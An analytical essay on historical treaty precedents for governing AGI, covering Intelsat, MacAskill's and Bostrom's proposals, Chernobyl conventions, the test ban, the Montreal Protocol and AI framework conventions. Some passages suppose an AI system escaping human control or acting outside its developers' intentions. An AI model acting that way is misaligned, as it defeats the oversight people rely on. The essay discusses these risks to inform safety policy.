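| Manager | Comsat | Comsat for six years, then Intelsat's own staff |
| Separate satellite systems | Not allowed | Allowed after consultation |

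Under the 40 per cent cap, if American use justified 52 per cent of the votes on the new board of governors, the other governors split the extra 12 points equally, which helped the smallest most. The United States could still prevent a two-thirds majority of the votes by itself. But on a board of twenty, seventeen governors could pass a decision whatever their share of the votes, so the United States needed three allies to be sure of blocking one.

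The interim agreement let members start work and choose a satellite years before they agreed on who should control the system, and they did later renegotiate it as promised. But it had no expiry date, so it stayed in force until the permanent terms replaced it on 12 February 1973, three years after the target. The delay kept the old voting shares in place and Comsat as manager, so the Americans had little reason to hurry. A fixed end date would have put more pressure on them.

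The partners were also delayed in building their own satellites. Europe had no suitable rocket until 1979, and from 1965 a White House order forbade American launches of communications satellites outside Intelsat. France and West Germany got a regional satellite into orbit only in 1974, on an American rocket.

### Rivals and privatisation

The United States invited the Soviet Union several times in 1963 to discuss the system, without success. When the two sides talked in 1964, the American delegation explained why the United States should have the main influence at first, according to the US State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Switzerland to the Department of State*. The Soviet Union proposed its own system, Intersputnik, in 1968 and launched it in 1971, but it remained small. Most Soviet long-distance traffic was domestic, so Moscow had little commercial reason to compete.

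Companies were a bigger threat to Intelsat. *The Great Satellite Shootout* (Cowhey and Aronson, 1985) describes an attack on its monopoly led by Orion, a company with no satellites and no known customers. The Reagan administration had allowed competition in 1984, and the first transatlantic fibre-optic cable followed in 1988. In July 2001 Intelsat transferred its satellites and financial assets to a private company. A small treaty organisation, ITSO, remained to check that the company kept serving all countries. According to *Chairman Document Combining all TORS* (2026), ITSO is still looking for a way to make the company pay for ITSO's minimum budget.

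### An Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill turned the model into a plan, with a draft treaty, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He calls it work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong.

The founders would be the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries that the chip industry depends on (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Other countries and very large companies could buy in later. The project would hire one or more AI companies and pay for training runs three to ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. Members would ban any other training run above 10²⁷ FLOP unless the project approved it and could check that the model would not learn to automate AI research. The project could change this limit as algorithms improved.

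Countries outside the project that also stopped frontier training would be "in good standing". They would receive some of the profits, access to the project's models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that kept training would lose all AI-related trade.

The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent would go to countries in good standing, and later members could buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages. Votes would be in proportion to equity, but companies would have no votes. The United States could decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as setting the AI's goals or releasing a model, would need two thirds of the votes.

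Under that two-thirds rule, the United States could pass major decisions alone unless the treaty counts shares that nobody can vote. Before anyone buys the 23 per cent, only 77 per cent of the equity has an owner, and the American 52 per cent is 67.5 per cent of that. The same is true if companies buy all of the 23 per cent, because their shares carry no votes. MacAskill's summary of the plan prevents this by also requiring the consent of two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, but the draft treaty omits that condition. The 1964 rule was safer because it always required votes beyond the largest member's own, whatever that member's share.

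The plan also has physical checks on the United States. Half of the computers would be outside the country, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. If the technology allows it, the project would encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could use them unless six founders agreed. This would protect the weights better in storage than in use, because a data centre has to decrypt a model to run it, and half the data centres would be on American soil.

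The treaty would be temporary, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The analogy with Intelsat is weakest here, because in 1964 the American lead was expected to shrink, so the Europeans could accept poor terms and wait. A country that controls the first AGI might pull further ahead, and its partners would then renegotiate from a worse position than they started in. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that the United States may be less willing to give up later influence if its dominance is growing. The shutdown switches could give the partners some leverage, but only if the switches still worked.

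### Theft, China and Washington's motives

MacAskill concedes that involving more countries could make it harder to protect the weights from theft. He responds that the Five Eyes already share secrets, that one project is easier to guard than several competing companies, and that countries in good standing would have less reason to steal because they would share in the profits.

Leaving China out could lead to a race or a conflict. MacAskill would not make China a founder, because the United States would probably refuse, but would invite it to join later. Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips, would not be a founder either, to make China more likely to join. The Soviet Union's absence from Intelsat did little harm to anyone because it was behind in the technology and had few international customers. China, however, is only months behind in AI, and a trade ban might not persuade it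 to stop training in return for a minority stake.

It is also unclear why the United States would share something it could build alone. MacAskill argues that sharing would bring in allied money and talent and secure the supply of chips. Allies could also threaten to withhold equipment such as the Dutch company ASML's lithography machines, close their markets or start a rival project, and a few might threaten to attack data centres. MacAskill admits that many of these threats look unlikely today, but thinks governments would behave differently if they believed AGI was close and feared losing all power. That is plausible for the Netherlands, whose machines are hard to replace. But the satellite system needed ground stations abroad, whereas a company can sell AI to other countries over the internet.

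Military uses are harder to separate from civilian ones for AI than they were for satellites in the 1960s. Armed forces could run their own satellites, and Intelsat's permanent agreement exempted systems built solely for national security. If an AI treaty had the same exemption, a member could avoid the ban by training a frontier model for its military. MacAskill and Hadshar suggest limiting full access to a small group of close allies, and hope that AI could help monitor how members use the models.

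### Open global investment

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) suggests a rival model that would not need a new institution. One or more ordinary companies would develop AGI under the laws of their host country, probably the United States, and people and governments worldwide could buy shares. The company could reserve shares with many more votes for citizens of countries that accept rules on responsible AI. The host government would promise not to nationalise the company. Bostrom regards the present situation as a rough version of this model.

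Bostrom's main argument for using a company is speed, because a company can sell shares without waiting for a treaty. Selling shares would also spare governments the cost of training AI. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. At that price, the eight smaller founders of an Intelsat for AGI would owe $150 billion for their 15 per cent share.

Bostrom also thinks that property rights may be safer than treaties in the United States. Congress can override a treaty with a later law, but the Constitution requires compensation when the government takes property, including property that foreigners own. Britain and the United States agreed in 1943 and 1944 to keep cooperating on atomic energy after the war, but Congress cut Britain off in 1946. Rich and powerful shareholders would also have a personal reason to resist a seizure.

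Bostrom accepts that a government-run project might look more legitimate, and that the United States would collect most of the tax on an American company. A reader who had turned down an early chance to invest in the AI company Anthropic objected that the model would reward founders and investors who had made AI more dangerous. One reply was that governments could tax very large gains without confiscating them.

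Open investment would give foreigners a share of the profits but much less control. The host government could still decide which models the company builds and who may use them, and rival countries could keep training their own. The legal protection is also mostly financial. One of Bostrom's examples is the Black Hills, which the United States took from the Sioux in the 1870s in breach of a treaty. In 1980 the Supreme Court awarded the Sioux about $100 million, but they have refused the money because they want the land back. Compensation might likewise not satisfy a foreign shareholder who lost a vote on superintelligence.

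## The treaties that followed the Chernobyl accident in 1986

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine and spread radioactive fallout across Europe. Governments adopted two binding treaties that September, and one entered into force in October. This speed makes Chernobyl an attractive precedent for people who think a disaster could push governments into regulating AI, but the two treaties covered only reporting nuclear accidents and helping afterwards. A treaty on making reactors safer took another eight years, and its duties were much vaguer.

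### From accident to treaty in five months

The Soviet Union took nearly three days to disclose the accident, and by then a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. On 21 May the IAEA's board decided to have government experts draft agreements. The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) records that experts from sixty-two countries met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August and finished drafting two agreements. The agency's members adopted them by consensus on 26 September. Fifty countries signed immediately, including the United States and the Soviet Union, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986).

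The notification convention could enter into force once any three countries had joined, whereas the UN Charter had needed all five great powers. A government could also join by signature alone if its own law allowed. The convention therefore entered into force on 27 October. Most countries with nuclear power stations had promised to follow it until then. The assistance convention entered into force the following February.

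The four weeks of drafting in 1986 followed four years of preparation. In 1982 an IAEA expert group had recommended that neighbouring countries agree in advance on which accidents to report. A second group, which included Soviet experts, worked out the details in 1984, and the IAEA published them as *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985). Under these guidelines, countries should report a release that might cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance". The convention uses almost the same test and a similar list of information to share. The IAEA had also published guidelines on emergency assistance in January 1984.

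The guidelines didn't help in April 1986 because they were only advice to countries that wanted to make arrangements with their neighbours. When reporters asked Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, what difference the convention would have made, he replied that guidelines are not the same as an obligation. The leader of the Soviet delegation blamed the delay on a failure to realise how bad the accident was and that contamination would cross the border. If that was true, a legal duty might not have brought the news much sooner.

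### What a country has to report

If a reactor leaks radioactive material, the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) requires the country's government to consider whether the material may cross a border and could affect safety in another country. If so, the government must immediately tell the IAEA and the countries at risk what happened, when and where. It must then send what it knows about the cause, the size of the release, the weather and any protective measures. The IAEA passes the warning on to its other members. Every party must also have a contact point that is available at all hours.

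The country that had the accident makes both judgments, which Italy opposed during the drafting. Its expert argued that other countries need time to prepare, so the duty to warn them should apply until it is clear that the accident will not affect them. Italy first proposed a duty to report every significant release, whether or not it crossed a border. It then joined Austria and Switzerland in offering a compromise, but some experts said the compromise went beyond the group's mandate.

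A bigger dispute concerned nuclear weapons. Many governments wanted the convention to cover weapons accidents and tests, but until the day before the final session the American expert had instructions to oppose even an implicit reference to them. The chairman resolved this with a one-sentence article that says countries "may" report other accidents, without requiring them to. The five nuclear-weapon states then separately pledged to report weapons accidents that seemed likely to affect a neighbour. Sweden very reluctantly accepted the omission of weapons from the binding duties, although its expert pointed out that no earlier multilateral agreement had contained binding duties of this type.

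The convention has no inspectors or penalties. A party can take a dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice after a year, but any country can opt out of this when it joins. France reserved the right to opt out and said countries could withhold information to protect their national security.

In autumn 2017 monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of ruthenium-106, which scientists later traced to the southern Urals, probably to a Russian plant that reprocesses nuclear fuel. No country reported an accident. The levels outside Russia were too low to harm anyone, so the release may have fallen below the convention's threshold for reporting, and Russia may not have broken the convention even if the plant was the source.

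The assistance convention requires even less. A country asked for help must say promptly whether it can give any, but it doesn't have to give it. Most of the text covers practical questions such as who directs the foreign teams, who pays them and what legal immunity they have.

### Why safety rules took longer

The notification convention sets out what a country must do after an accident, but not how to prevent one. The IAEA's *Draft of a Final Document* (1986), which diplomats prepared for the September meeting, reaffirmed that each country is responsible for the safety of its own nuclear plants. The agency raised its safety budget from $6 million to $8 million a year and planned to increase its voluntary inspections of power stations from three a year to about twenty by 1988. Blix said the agency would also consider mandatory minimum standards.

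Governments began drafting the Convention on Nuclear Safety in the early 1990s, when the collapse of the Soviet Union had made Western governments more worried about its old reactors, and adopted it in June 1994. The convention covers only civilian power stations on land. Members must have a regulator that is separate from the nuclear industry, take "appropriate steps" on a range of safety matters, and report to one another at least every three years. If a member can't make an existing plant safe enough, it should close the plant as soon as practically possible, but it may take account of its energy needs and the economic cost. There are no inspections or penalties. The convention entered into force in October 1996, after twenty-two ratifications, at least seventeen of which had to come from countries with reactors.

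Cost probably explains most of the difference. A duty to report requires almost nothing of a government until it has an accident, and in 1986 governments also wanted to restore public confidence in nuclear power. Strict safety standards would have forced some of them to rebuild or close reactors they relied on for electricity.

After the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, Switzerland proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety to require existing plants to meet stricter standards where reasonably practicable. The members couldn't agree, and in February 2015 they adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

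### The test ban of 1963

The Partial Test Ban Treaty shows that a crisis can produce a precise duty. In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The following July, American, British and Soviet negotiators took eleven days in Moscow to agree on a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty entered into force on 10 October 1963.

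The three governments had been discussing a complete ban since 1958 but could not agree on inspections, which were needed because instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. By early 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. The negotiators in Moscow solved the problem by leaving underground tests out of the treaty. Each side could detect the other kinds of test from a distance, so the treaty needed no inspectors and no new institution.

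The United States and Britain had presented a draft of a partial ban in August 1962, two months before the crisis, and the Soviet Union had rejected it. The crisis seems to have made the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, more willing to accept such a ban. Other influences were public alarm about radioactive fallout and the Soviet Union's quarrel with China, which was building its own bomb.

Leaving out underground tests allowed a quick agreement, but the superpowers moved their testing underground and carried out more tests after 1963 than before it. France and China refused to join. The comprehensive treaty meant to complete the ban has lacked its required ratifications since 1996.

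### The Pandemic Agreement

Covid-19 killed far more people than Chernobyl, but the main treaty that followed it still binds no country. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency in January 2020. Its members decided to negotiate a treaty in December 2021 and adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025.

WHO member states could adopt the Pandemic Agreement only by postponing the hardest question, "pathogen access and benefit-sharing", to an annex. The annex would require countries to quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens in return for fair access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them. Countries can't sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is finished, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026).

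The negotiators missed their first deadline, the WHO's annual assembly in May 2026. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reported in July that rich countries wanted users to have anonymous access to genetic sequences. Poorer countries would have to share their data without knowing who had profited from it. In October, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) described continuing talks over which pathogens the system should cover and what laboratories should do. The ninth round ended on 13 November with progress but no final text. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) lists three more rounds between January and March, and the new target is the assembly of May 2027.

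The WHO had more success amending its existing rules. Its International Health Regulations require countries to report outbreaks, and amendments to them bind every member that does not reject them in time. Members adopted a set of amendments in June 2024, including a new "pandemic emergency" alert. These entered into force in September 2025, though the United States rejected them.

### Waiting for an AI crisis

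Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the British research institute Chatham House, argue that rapid progress on global AI rules may be possible only after a crisis. They think binding agreement is close to impossible today because the United States has no reason to constrain its own industry through a treaty, and China can't accept inspections that would give outsiders access to model weights. They add that international bodies can't enforce rules, companies know much more than regulators, and governments disagree about basic facts. A crisis could change this by making inaction worse for governments than cooperation, giving leaders less time to delay and weakening the people who normally block decisions. Possible crises include AI failures that freeze financial markets, autonomous weapons that attack the wrong target, and the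 loss of control over an AI system.

The paper compares the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry attack of 2017 (malicious software that locked more than 200,000 computers in a day) and Covid-19. It concludes that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules if:

- the problem is clear and undeniable;
- it hurts all the major powers equally;
- it happens in a field where people trust the experts;
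- institutions that can coordinate a response already exist.

These conditions are plausible, but the paper draws them from the same three cases that it uses to support them. Chernobyl and the 1963 test ban do not fit them especially well. The harm from Chernobyl was very uneven and one government was clearly to blame, yet governments adopted two treaties in five months. The test ban did not depend on any existing institution. The type of duty also varied a great deal between crises:

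| Crisis | Result | Time to agreement | Binding duty | Already in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban missile crisis | Partial Test Ban Treaty | 9 months | Stop most kinds of nuclear test | Western draft treaty |
| Chernobyl | Notification and assistance conventions | 5 months | Report some accidents, answer requests for help | IAEA guidelines |
| Chernobyl | Convention on Nuclear Safety | 8 years | General safety duties, regular reports | IAEA safety standards |
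| Financial crisis | Basel III bank rules | About 2 years | None by treaty, but national laws apply them | Earlier Basel rules |
| WannaCry | Renewed support for UN norms on cyberattacks | – | None | Norms from 2015 |
| Covid-19 | Amended health regulations | Over 4 years | Wider duties on outbreaks | The regulations |
| Covid-19 | Pandemic Agreement | Over 5 years | None yet | No draft |

Wilkinson and colleagues write that Chernobyl forced countries to cooperate on nuclear safety through binding conventions that the Cold War had blocked. This is true of reporting and assistance, but much less true of safety itself. Among these cases, only the test ban quickly made powerful countries stop something they had been doing, and it covered only the tests that countries could detect from outside.

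An AI disaster might therefore lead quickly to a duty to report incidents, and the channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 is already a step in that direction. Fallout drifts across borders and sets off other countries' instruments, as it did in Sweden, but other governments might not notice if a company lost control of a model or a thief copied its weights. A reporting duty for AI would need a way to find out about incidents that a government or company wanted to hide.

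The paper recommends preparing "off-the-shelf" treaties now. Governments would agree on the main duties, the terminology, the outline of enforcement and the "red lines", or levels of risk that would trigger a response. They would leave some parts adjustable to fit the crisis. National AI safety institutes would get a formal role in emergencies, and developers would build in ways to shut their systems down. Diplomats and technical experts would set up private channels in advance.

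This advice fits the history well, because every fast agreement in the table built on an existing text. But a draft alone is not enough. Switzerland had a written amendment after Fukushima, and the Soviet Union rejected the partial test ban when first shown it. The paper also warns that poorer countries had little say over the banking rules that followed the financial crisis, and that countries unprepared for an AI crisis could likewise have rules imposed on them.

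Waiting is also much riskier for some AI dangers than for others. Governments could learn from Chernobyl because the damage, though terrible, was limited. If an AI system escaped human control permanently, there might be no time to negotiate afterwards. The paper calls its approach second-best to governments acting before a crisis.

Verification would take the longest to prepare. The negotiators of the 1963 test ban could leave out the tests they couldn't check and still ban the ones that spread the most fallout. A cap on training compute would be harder to split in this way, because it depends on knowing what chips are doing inside other countries' data centres. The secure chip meters that could show this would take years to develop and deploy. If governments began that work only after a crisis, they would probably have a treaty text long before they could check compliance.

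## The Montreal Protocol: rules that could be tightened without a new treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 protects the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Like the treaties that followed Chernobyl, it began with modest duties. Members promised only to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by the late 1990s. But the treaty let them tighten the limits by a vote, and industrialised countries banned those chemicals from 1996, except for a few essential uses. Every member of the UN has since joined. Several researchers want an AI treaty that could become stricter in the same way.

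### From Vienna to Montreal

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases would destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but the European Community, whose companies exported large amounts, resisted anything stricter than a cap on production capacity. Governments had not settled this dispute when they met in Vienna in March 1985, so they adopted a framework convention. The Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer required members to take "appropriate measures" and share research but did not limit any chemical. The governments agreed to keep negotiating a protocol.

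In May 1985 three British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third since the 1970s. Nobody had established the cause of this "ozone hole" when the Protocol was negotiated. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that for this reason the hole, which people often credit with producing the Protocol, did not influence the talks. The results of the research flights that pointed to CFCs came out two weeks after the signing. The hole probably made voters and ministers take the danger more seriously, and it had a clearer effect on the later decisions to tighten the limits.

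American chemical makers had fought CFC controls for years, but in September 1986, before formal negotiations began, the industry's lobby group and DuPont, the world's largest CFC maker, said they would accept an international limit. They expected Congress to regulate them anyway, and a treaty would bind their European competitors too. DuPont had also worked on substitutes, which cost more than CFCs and would sell only if governments restricted CFCs. The economist Scott Barrett (2008) notes in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that the companies making the harmful chemicals were the ones best placed to make the replacements, so the treaty gave them a new market in place of the old one.

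Negotiations resumed in December 1986 and took nine months. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Protocol on 16 September 1987. It entered into force on 1 January 1989, just over three months after the Vienna Convention.

### Limits that members can tighten

The Protocol's minimum participation clause required ratification by at least eleven members that together accounted for at least two thirds of the world's use of the controlled chemicals in 1986. The United States and the European Community each used somewhat under a third. If either had stayed out, almost every other large user would have had to join. Unlike the UN Charter, the clause did not name any country whose ratification was required.

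The original *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (reprinted 1988) froze CFC use at its 1986 level from mid-1989 and then cut it in two steps. Expert panels review the limits at least every four years. The members can then adopt an "adjustment", which changes the size or date of the cuts in any chemical already on the list. They must first try to reach consensus, but if that fails, two thirds of the members voting can adopt the adjustment. Six months after members are notified, it binds all of them, including those that voted against it.

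Members used this power quickly:

| Meeting | CFC limit for industrialised countries, as a share of 1986 use |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 80 per cent from mid-1993, 50 per cent from mid-1998 |
| London, 1990 | 50 per cent from 1995, 15 per cent from 1997, zero from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 25 per cent from 1994, zero from 1996 |

Adjustments can take effect much sooner than amendments. At their London meeting, members agreed on the *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) on 29 June 1990, and these entered into force on 7 March 1991. Members also adopted an amendment there that covered more chemicals. Governments had to ratify it, so it entered into force only in August 1992, and it bound only the countries that accepted it.

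The voting rule has changed too. In 1987, the two-thirds majority also had to represent half of the members' total use of the chemicals, which favoured the largest users. Since the London amendment, it has instead needed to include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. Members have adopted every adjustment by consensus, but a lone objector knows that the others could outvote it. It also cannot opt out through a reservation, which the Protocol forbids. It can withdraw on a year's notice once it has been bound by the limits for four years, but it would then face the trade rules for non-members.

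### Trade, time and money

Under the current text of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), members had to stop importing the original controlled chemicals from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. The import ban also covers products that contain the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. The drafters considered banning goods that were made with CFCs but don't contain them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs, though experts decided this was impractical. A non-member could avoid the bans by showing that it kept to the protocol's limits.

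According to Barrett, members never had to impose the trade restrictions because the threat was enough. The threat was credible because members had their own reason to carry it out. If they had kept buying from non-members, CFC production could have moved to those countries, a problem economists call leakage.

Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person could delay each cut by ten years, but they had to reach the same final limits as other countries. This was not enough for China and India, which expected their people to buy many more refrigerators. So in London the members created a fund to pay the extra costs of complying, such as converting a refrigerator factory to a new coolant. Richer countries contribute according to the scale that sets their UN dues. The first three-year budget was $160 million, with another $80 million if China and India joined.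 China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By July 2007 contributions had reached $2.27 billion.

The Protocol has no international inspectors, and each member reports its own figures. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising for several years, although all production for ordinary uses should have ended by 2010. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions fell again. Other countries could detect the breach because the gas, like the radiation from Chernobyl, crossed their borders.

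### Ten countries and a trade ban

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, found that when many countries share a problem, a self-enforcing agreement, one that has to work without outside enforcement, can achieve little more than the countries would separately. An invented example shows this difficulty and how a trade ban can change it.

In a simple example, ten identical countries can each agree to cut their emissions. Each cut costs the country that makes it 5 and gives every country, including that one, a benefit of 1. If all ten cut, each gets a benefit of 10 at a cost of 5. But a country that leaves the agreement saves 5 and loses only the benefit of 1 from its own cut. This is true however many others stay, so no country stays.

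Now let trade with each partner be worth 1, and let members trade only with members. A country outside the treaty gets 1 from each member's cut and 1 from trade with each other outsider. This always adds up to 9, because each of the other nine countries is either a member or an outsider. If *n* others have joined, a country that joins them gets *n* + 1 from cuts and *n* from trade, and pays 5:

| Others already in | Joining | Staying out |
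|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 9 |
| 3 | 2 | 9 |
| 6 | 8 | 9 |
| 7 | 10 | 9 |
| 8 | 12 | 9 |
| 9 | 14 | 9 |

A country gains by joining only if at least seven others have joined. The treaty is therefore stable if all ten countries are in it, but the first few to join would lose heavily.

A minimum participation clause of eight solves this problem. Until the eighth country ratifies, no country has to make cuts or stop trading with others, so a country loses nothing by ratifying early. When the eighth ratifies, each member gets 10 instead of 9, and the last two countries then gain by joining. A minimum of seven would be riskier, because the seven members would get only 8 each until another country joined. A minimum of ten would let any one country block the treaty.

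The example assumes that members will stop trading with outsiders. When eight countries have joined, each loses its trade with the other two under the ban. Each member would get 12 instead of 10 if they all ignored the ban, and an outsider that expected them to do so would have no reason to join. Leakage helped with this problem in the Montreal Protocol because it gave members something to gain from the ban.

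The example also shows why the treaty has a fund. Suppose one of the ten countries is too poor to care about the ozone layer, so it gets no benefit from anyone's cuts. Once the other nine have joined, it gets 4 by joining (9 from trade, minus 5) and nothing by staying out. The trade ban would force it to join, leaving it worse off than before the treaty, when it had 9. If the other nine pay its cost of 5, it keeps the full 9. They pay about 0.56 each and gain 1 each from its cut. Barrett makes the same argument about Montreal, that the payments made the treaty fair and this made the trade threat legitimate.

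The ozone problem was relatively easy to solve because the United States, the largest user of CFCs, had good reason to cut them whatever other countries did. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that even if no other country acted, cutting CFCs would bring the United States more than a trillion dollars in benefits, mostly from fewer skin cancer deaths, at a cost of about $21 billion. Barrett calls the starting conditions "unusually favourable" but still thinks the treaty's design made a huge difference. These claims are compatible because favourable conditions can explain why the largest users agreed, while the trade ban and the fund better explain why nearly everyone else followed.

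### Why Kyoto did less

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 also belongs to a framework convention, the UN climate convention of 1992. *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007), points out that ozone-depleting chemicals and greenhouse gases both stay in the atmosphere for a very long time, and that no nation can make much progress on either problem alone. But replacing fossil fuels costs far more than replacing CFCs, and most of the benefit of any one country's cuts goes to other countries. Kyoto was therefore much closer to the example without the trade ban.

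Kyoto required industrialised countries to cut their emissions by about 5 per cent on average for the years 2008 to 2012, and set no limits for developing countries. It did not restrict trade with outsiders. After the United States rejected it in 2001, its minimum participation clause gave the remaining large emitters a lot of bargaining power. The United States had produced about 36 per cent of the emissions that counted towards the required 55 per cent, and Russia about 17. If both stayed out, the total could not pass 47. Canada and Japan obtained a generous allowance for the carbon that their forests absorb, and Russia did not ratify until late 2004. The treaty entered into force in February 2005, but meeting the clause had required weakening its limits.

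The penalties were also weak. A country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But it could demand a looser limit for that period as a condition of taking part, or stay out. The penalties would have become binding only through an amendment, which a country could decline to ratify. Canada's emissions in 2005 were about 30 per cent above its Kyoto target, and in 2011 it announced it was leaving.

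Barrett doubts that a general trade ban would have rescued Kyoto. Nearly every product takes energy to make, and two identical products can have very different carbon footprints. Crude restrictions might have started a trade war. Barrett's *Negotiating the next climate change treaty* (2009), written for the British think tank Policy Exchange, proposes separate treaties for single gases and industries. One candidate is aluminium, because ten companies make more than half of the world's supply and use only two smelting technologies. The paper also suggests using the Montreal Protocol to phase out hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016, the Protocol's members agreed to cut them sharply.

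### A framework convention for AI

Two proposals from 2024 would use the convention-and-protocol form for AI. Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, argue that a framework convention could prevent a split in which the United States and its allies write one set of rules on model safety, while China and many poorer countries write another on sharing AI's benefits. Both groups could accept general duties on both subjects and settle the details in later protocols. This would also give governments time to learn more about AI before they fix rules that would be hard to change.

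They take the main objection seriously, which is that a framework can stall at generalities. A government can sign the vague convention, refuse the protocols that would give it force, and claim to have acted. Villalobos and Maas also cite the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, who argues that needing a framework at all is a sign of political stalemate, so the protocols will be hard to negotiate too. The record partly supports this:

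| Framework convention | Protocol or later agreement | Gap between entries into force |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone (1985) | Montreal | Just over 3 months |
| Climate (1992) | Kyoto | 11 years |
| Climate (1992) | Paris | 22 years |
| Biodiversity (1992) | Cartagena, on genetically modified organisms | 10 years |
| Biodiversity (1992) | Nagoya, on sharing the benefits of genetic resources | 21 years |

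An AI framework that took ten years to produce its first protocol would probably be useless, because the technology is changing so quickly. Villalobos and Maas therefore recommend a hybrid. The convention would set precise duties wherever states already agree, start verification immediately, and oblige members to negotiate a list of protocols, perhaps by set dates. They hope the precise duties could include bans on some highly advanced systems, such as those that could plan far ahead or act outside their developers' intentions. As evidence that states share some common ground, they cite UN resolutions calling for "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI and a growing view among governments and experts that some kinds of AI should be off limits. But countries can support safe AI in a resolution without agreeing on which systems are unsafe. Frameworks are attractive when states can't yet agree on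 specifics, and the hybrid may need that agreement from the start.

Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a paper for the Canadian think tank CIGI, would keep the convention general but write a protocol on AI safety at the same time. The protocol would sort AI systems by risk:

- Negligible risk: no common international rules.
- Manageable risk: developers and users need a licence that meets global standards.
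- Tolerable risk: only a joint international laboratory may build and run the system.
- Unacceptable risk: nobody may build it until adequate safety methods exist.

The protocol proposed by Cass-Beggs and colleagues could begin with a core group of countries. A scientific commission would keep revising the risk assessments, and a political council could change the thresholds between the four levels. This comes close to Montreal's combination of expert panels and adjustments, and would suit AI well because any fixed limit on training compute soon goes out of date. But the proposal does not specify how the council would vote, or whether a change would bind a country that opposed it.

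Montreal's two voting rules would have different effects in an AI treaty. Under the 1987 rule, a majority would also have to represent half of the members' total AI computing capacity. The United States, which has about 75 per cent of the world's capacity, could block any change alone, while the other members could outvote China. The London rule would require a majority in each of two groups, which for AI would naturally be countries with frontier models and countries without them. If the first group contained only the United States and China, each would have a veto. China would presumably insist on something like the London rule. Members could then tighten the treaty's limits without ratification, but only if the United States and China both agreed.

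### Chips and markets as trade measures

Cass-Beggs and colleagues say that if AI advanced quickly and remained hard to control, the system would have to keep computing power away from anyone outside it. Members would sell advanced chips, chipmaking machines and perhaps cloud computing only to countries that followed the rules. Advanced chips are a good target for a trade ban because their few makers are mostly in the United States or countries friendly to it. Members would also have a reason to keep the ban, because every chip sold to an outsider could help it train the kinds of models that members had agreed not to train.

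Threatening to withhold advanced chips from countries that stay outside a treaty would put less pressure on China, because the United States has already restricted sales of those chips to China since 2022, although the terms have changed several times. The United States would instead have to offer to lift its restrictions if China joined and accepted inspection. That offer will become less valuable as China learns to make better chips of its own.

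The other option is to restrict market access. Villalobos and Maas suggest that members could require foreign companies to meet international standards on managing AI risks before selling in members' markets. This would put pressure on companies that need customers abroad, and it could influence countries that never joined. The requirement would be easy enough to apply to a paid service from a large company, much harder to apply to a model whose weights anyone can download, and almost impossible to apply to software or designs made with a forbidden model. The Montreal Protocol's experts gave up on the equivalent ban for goods made with CFCs.

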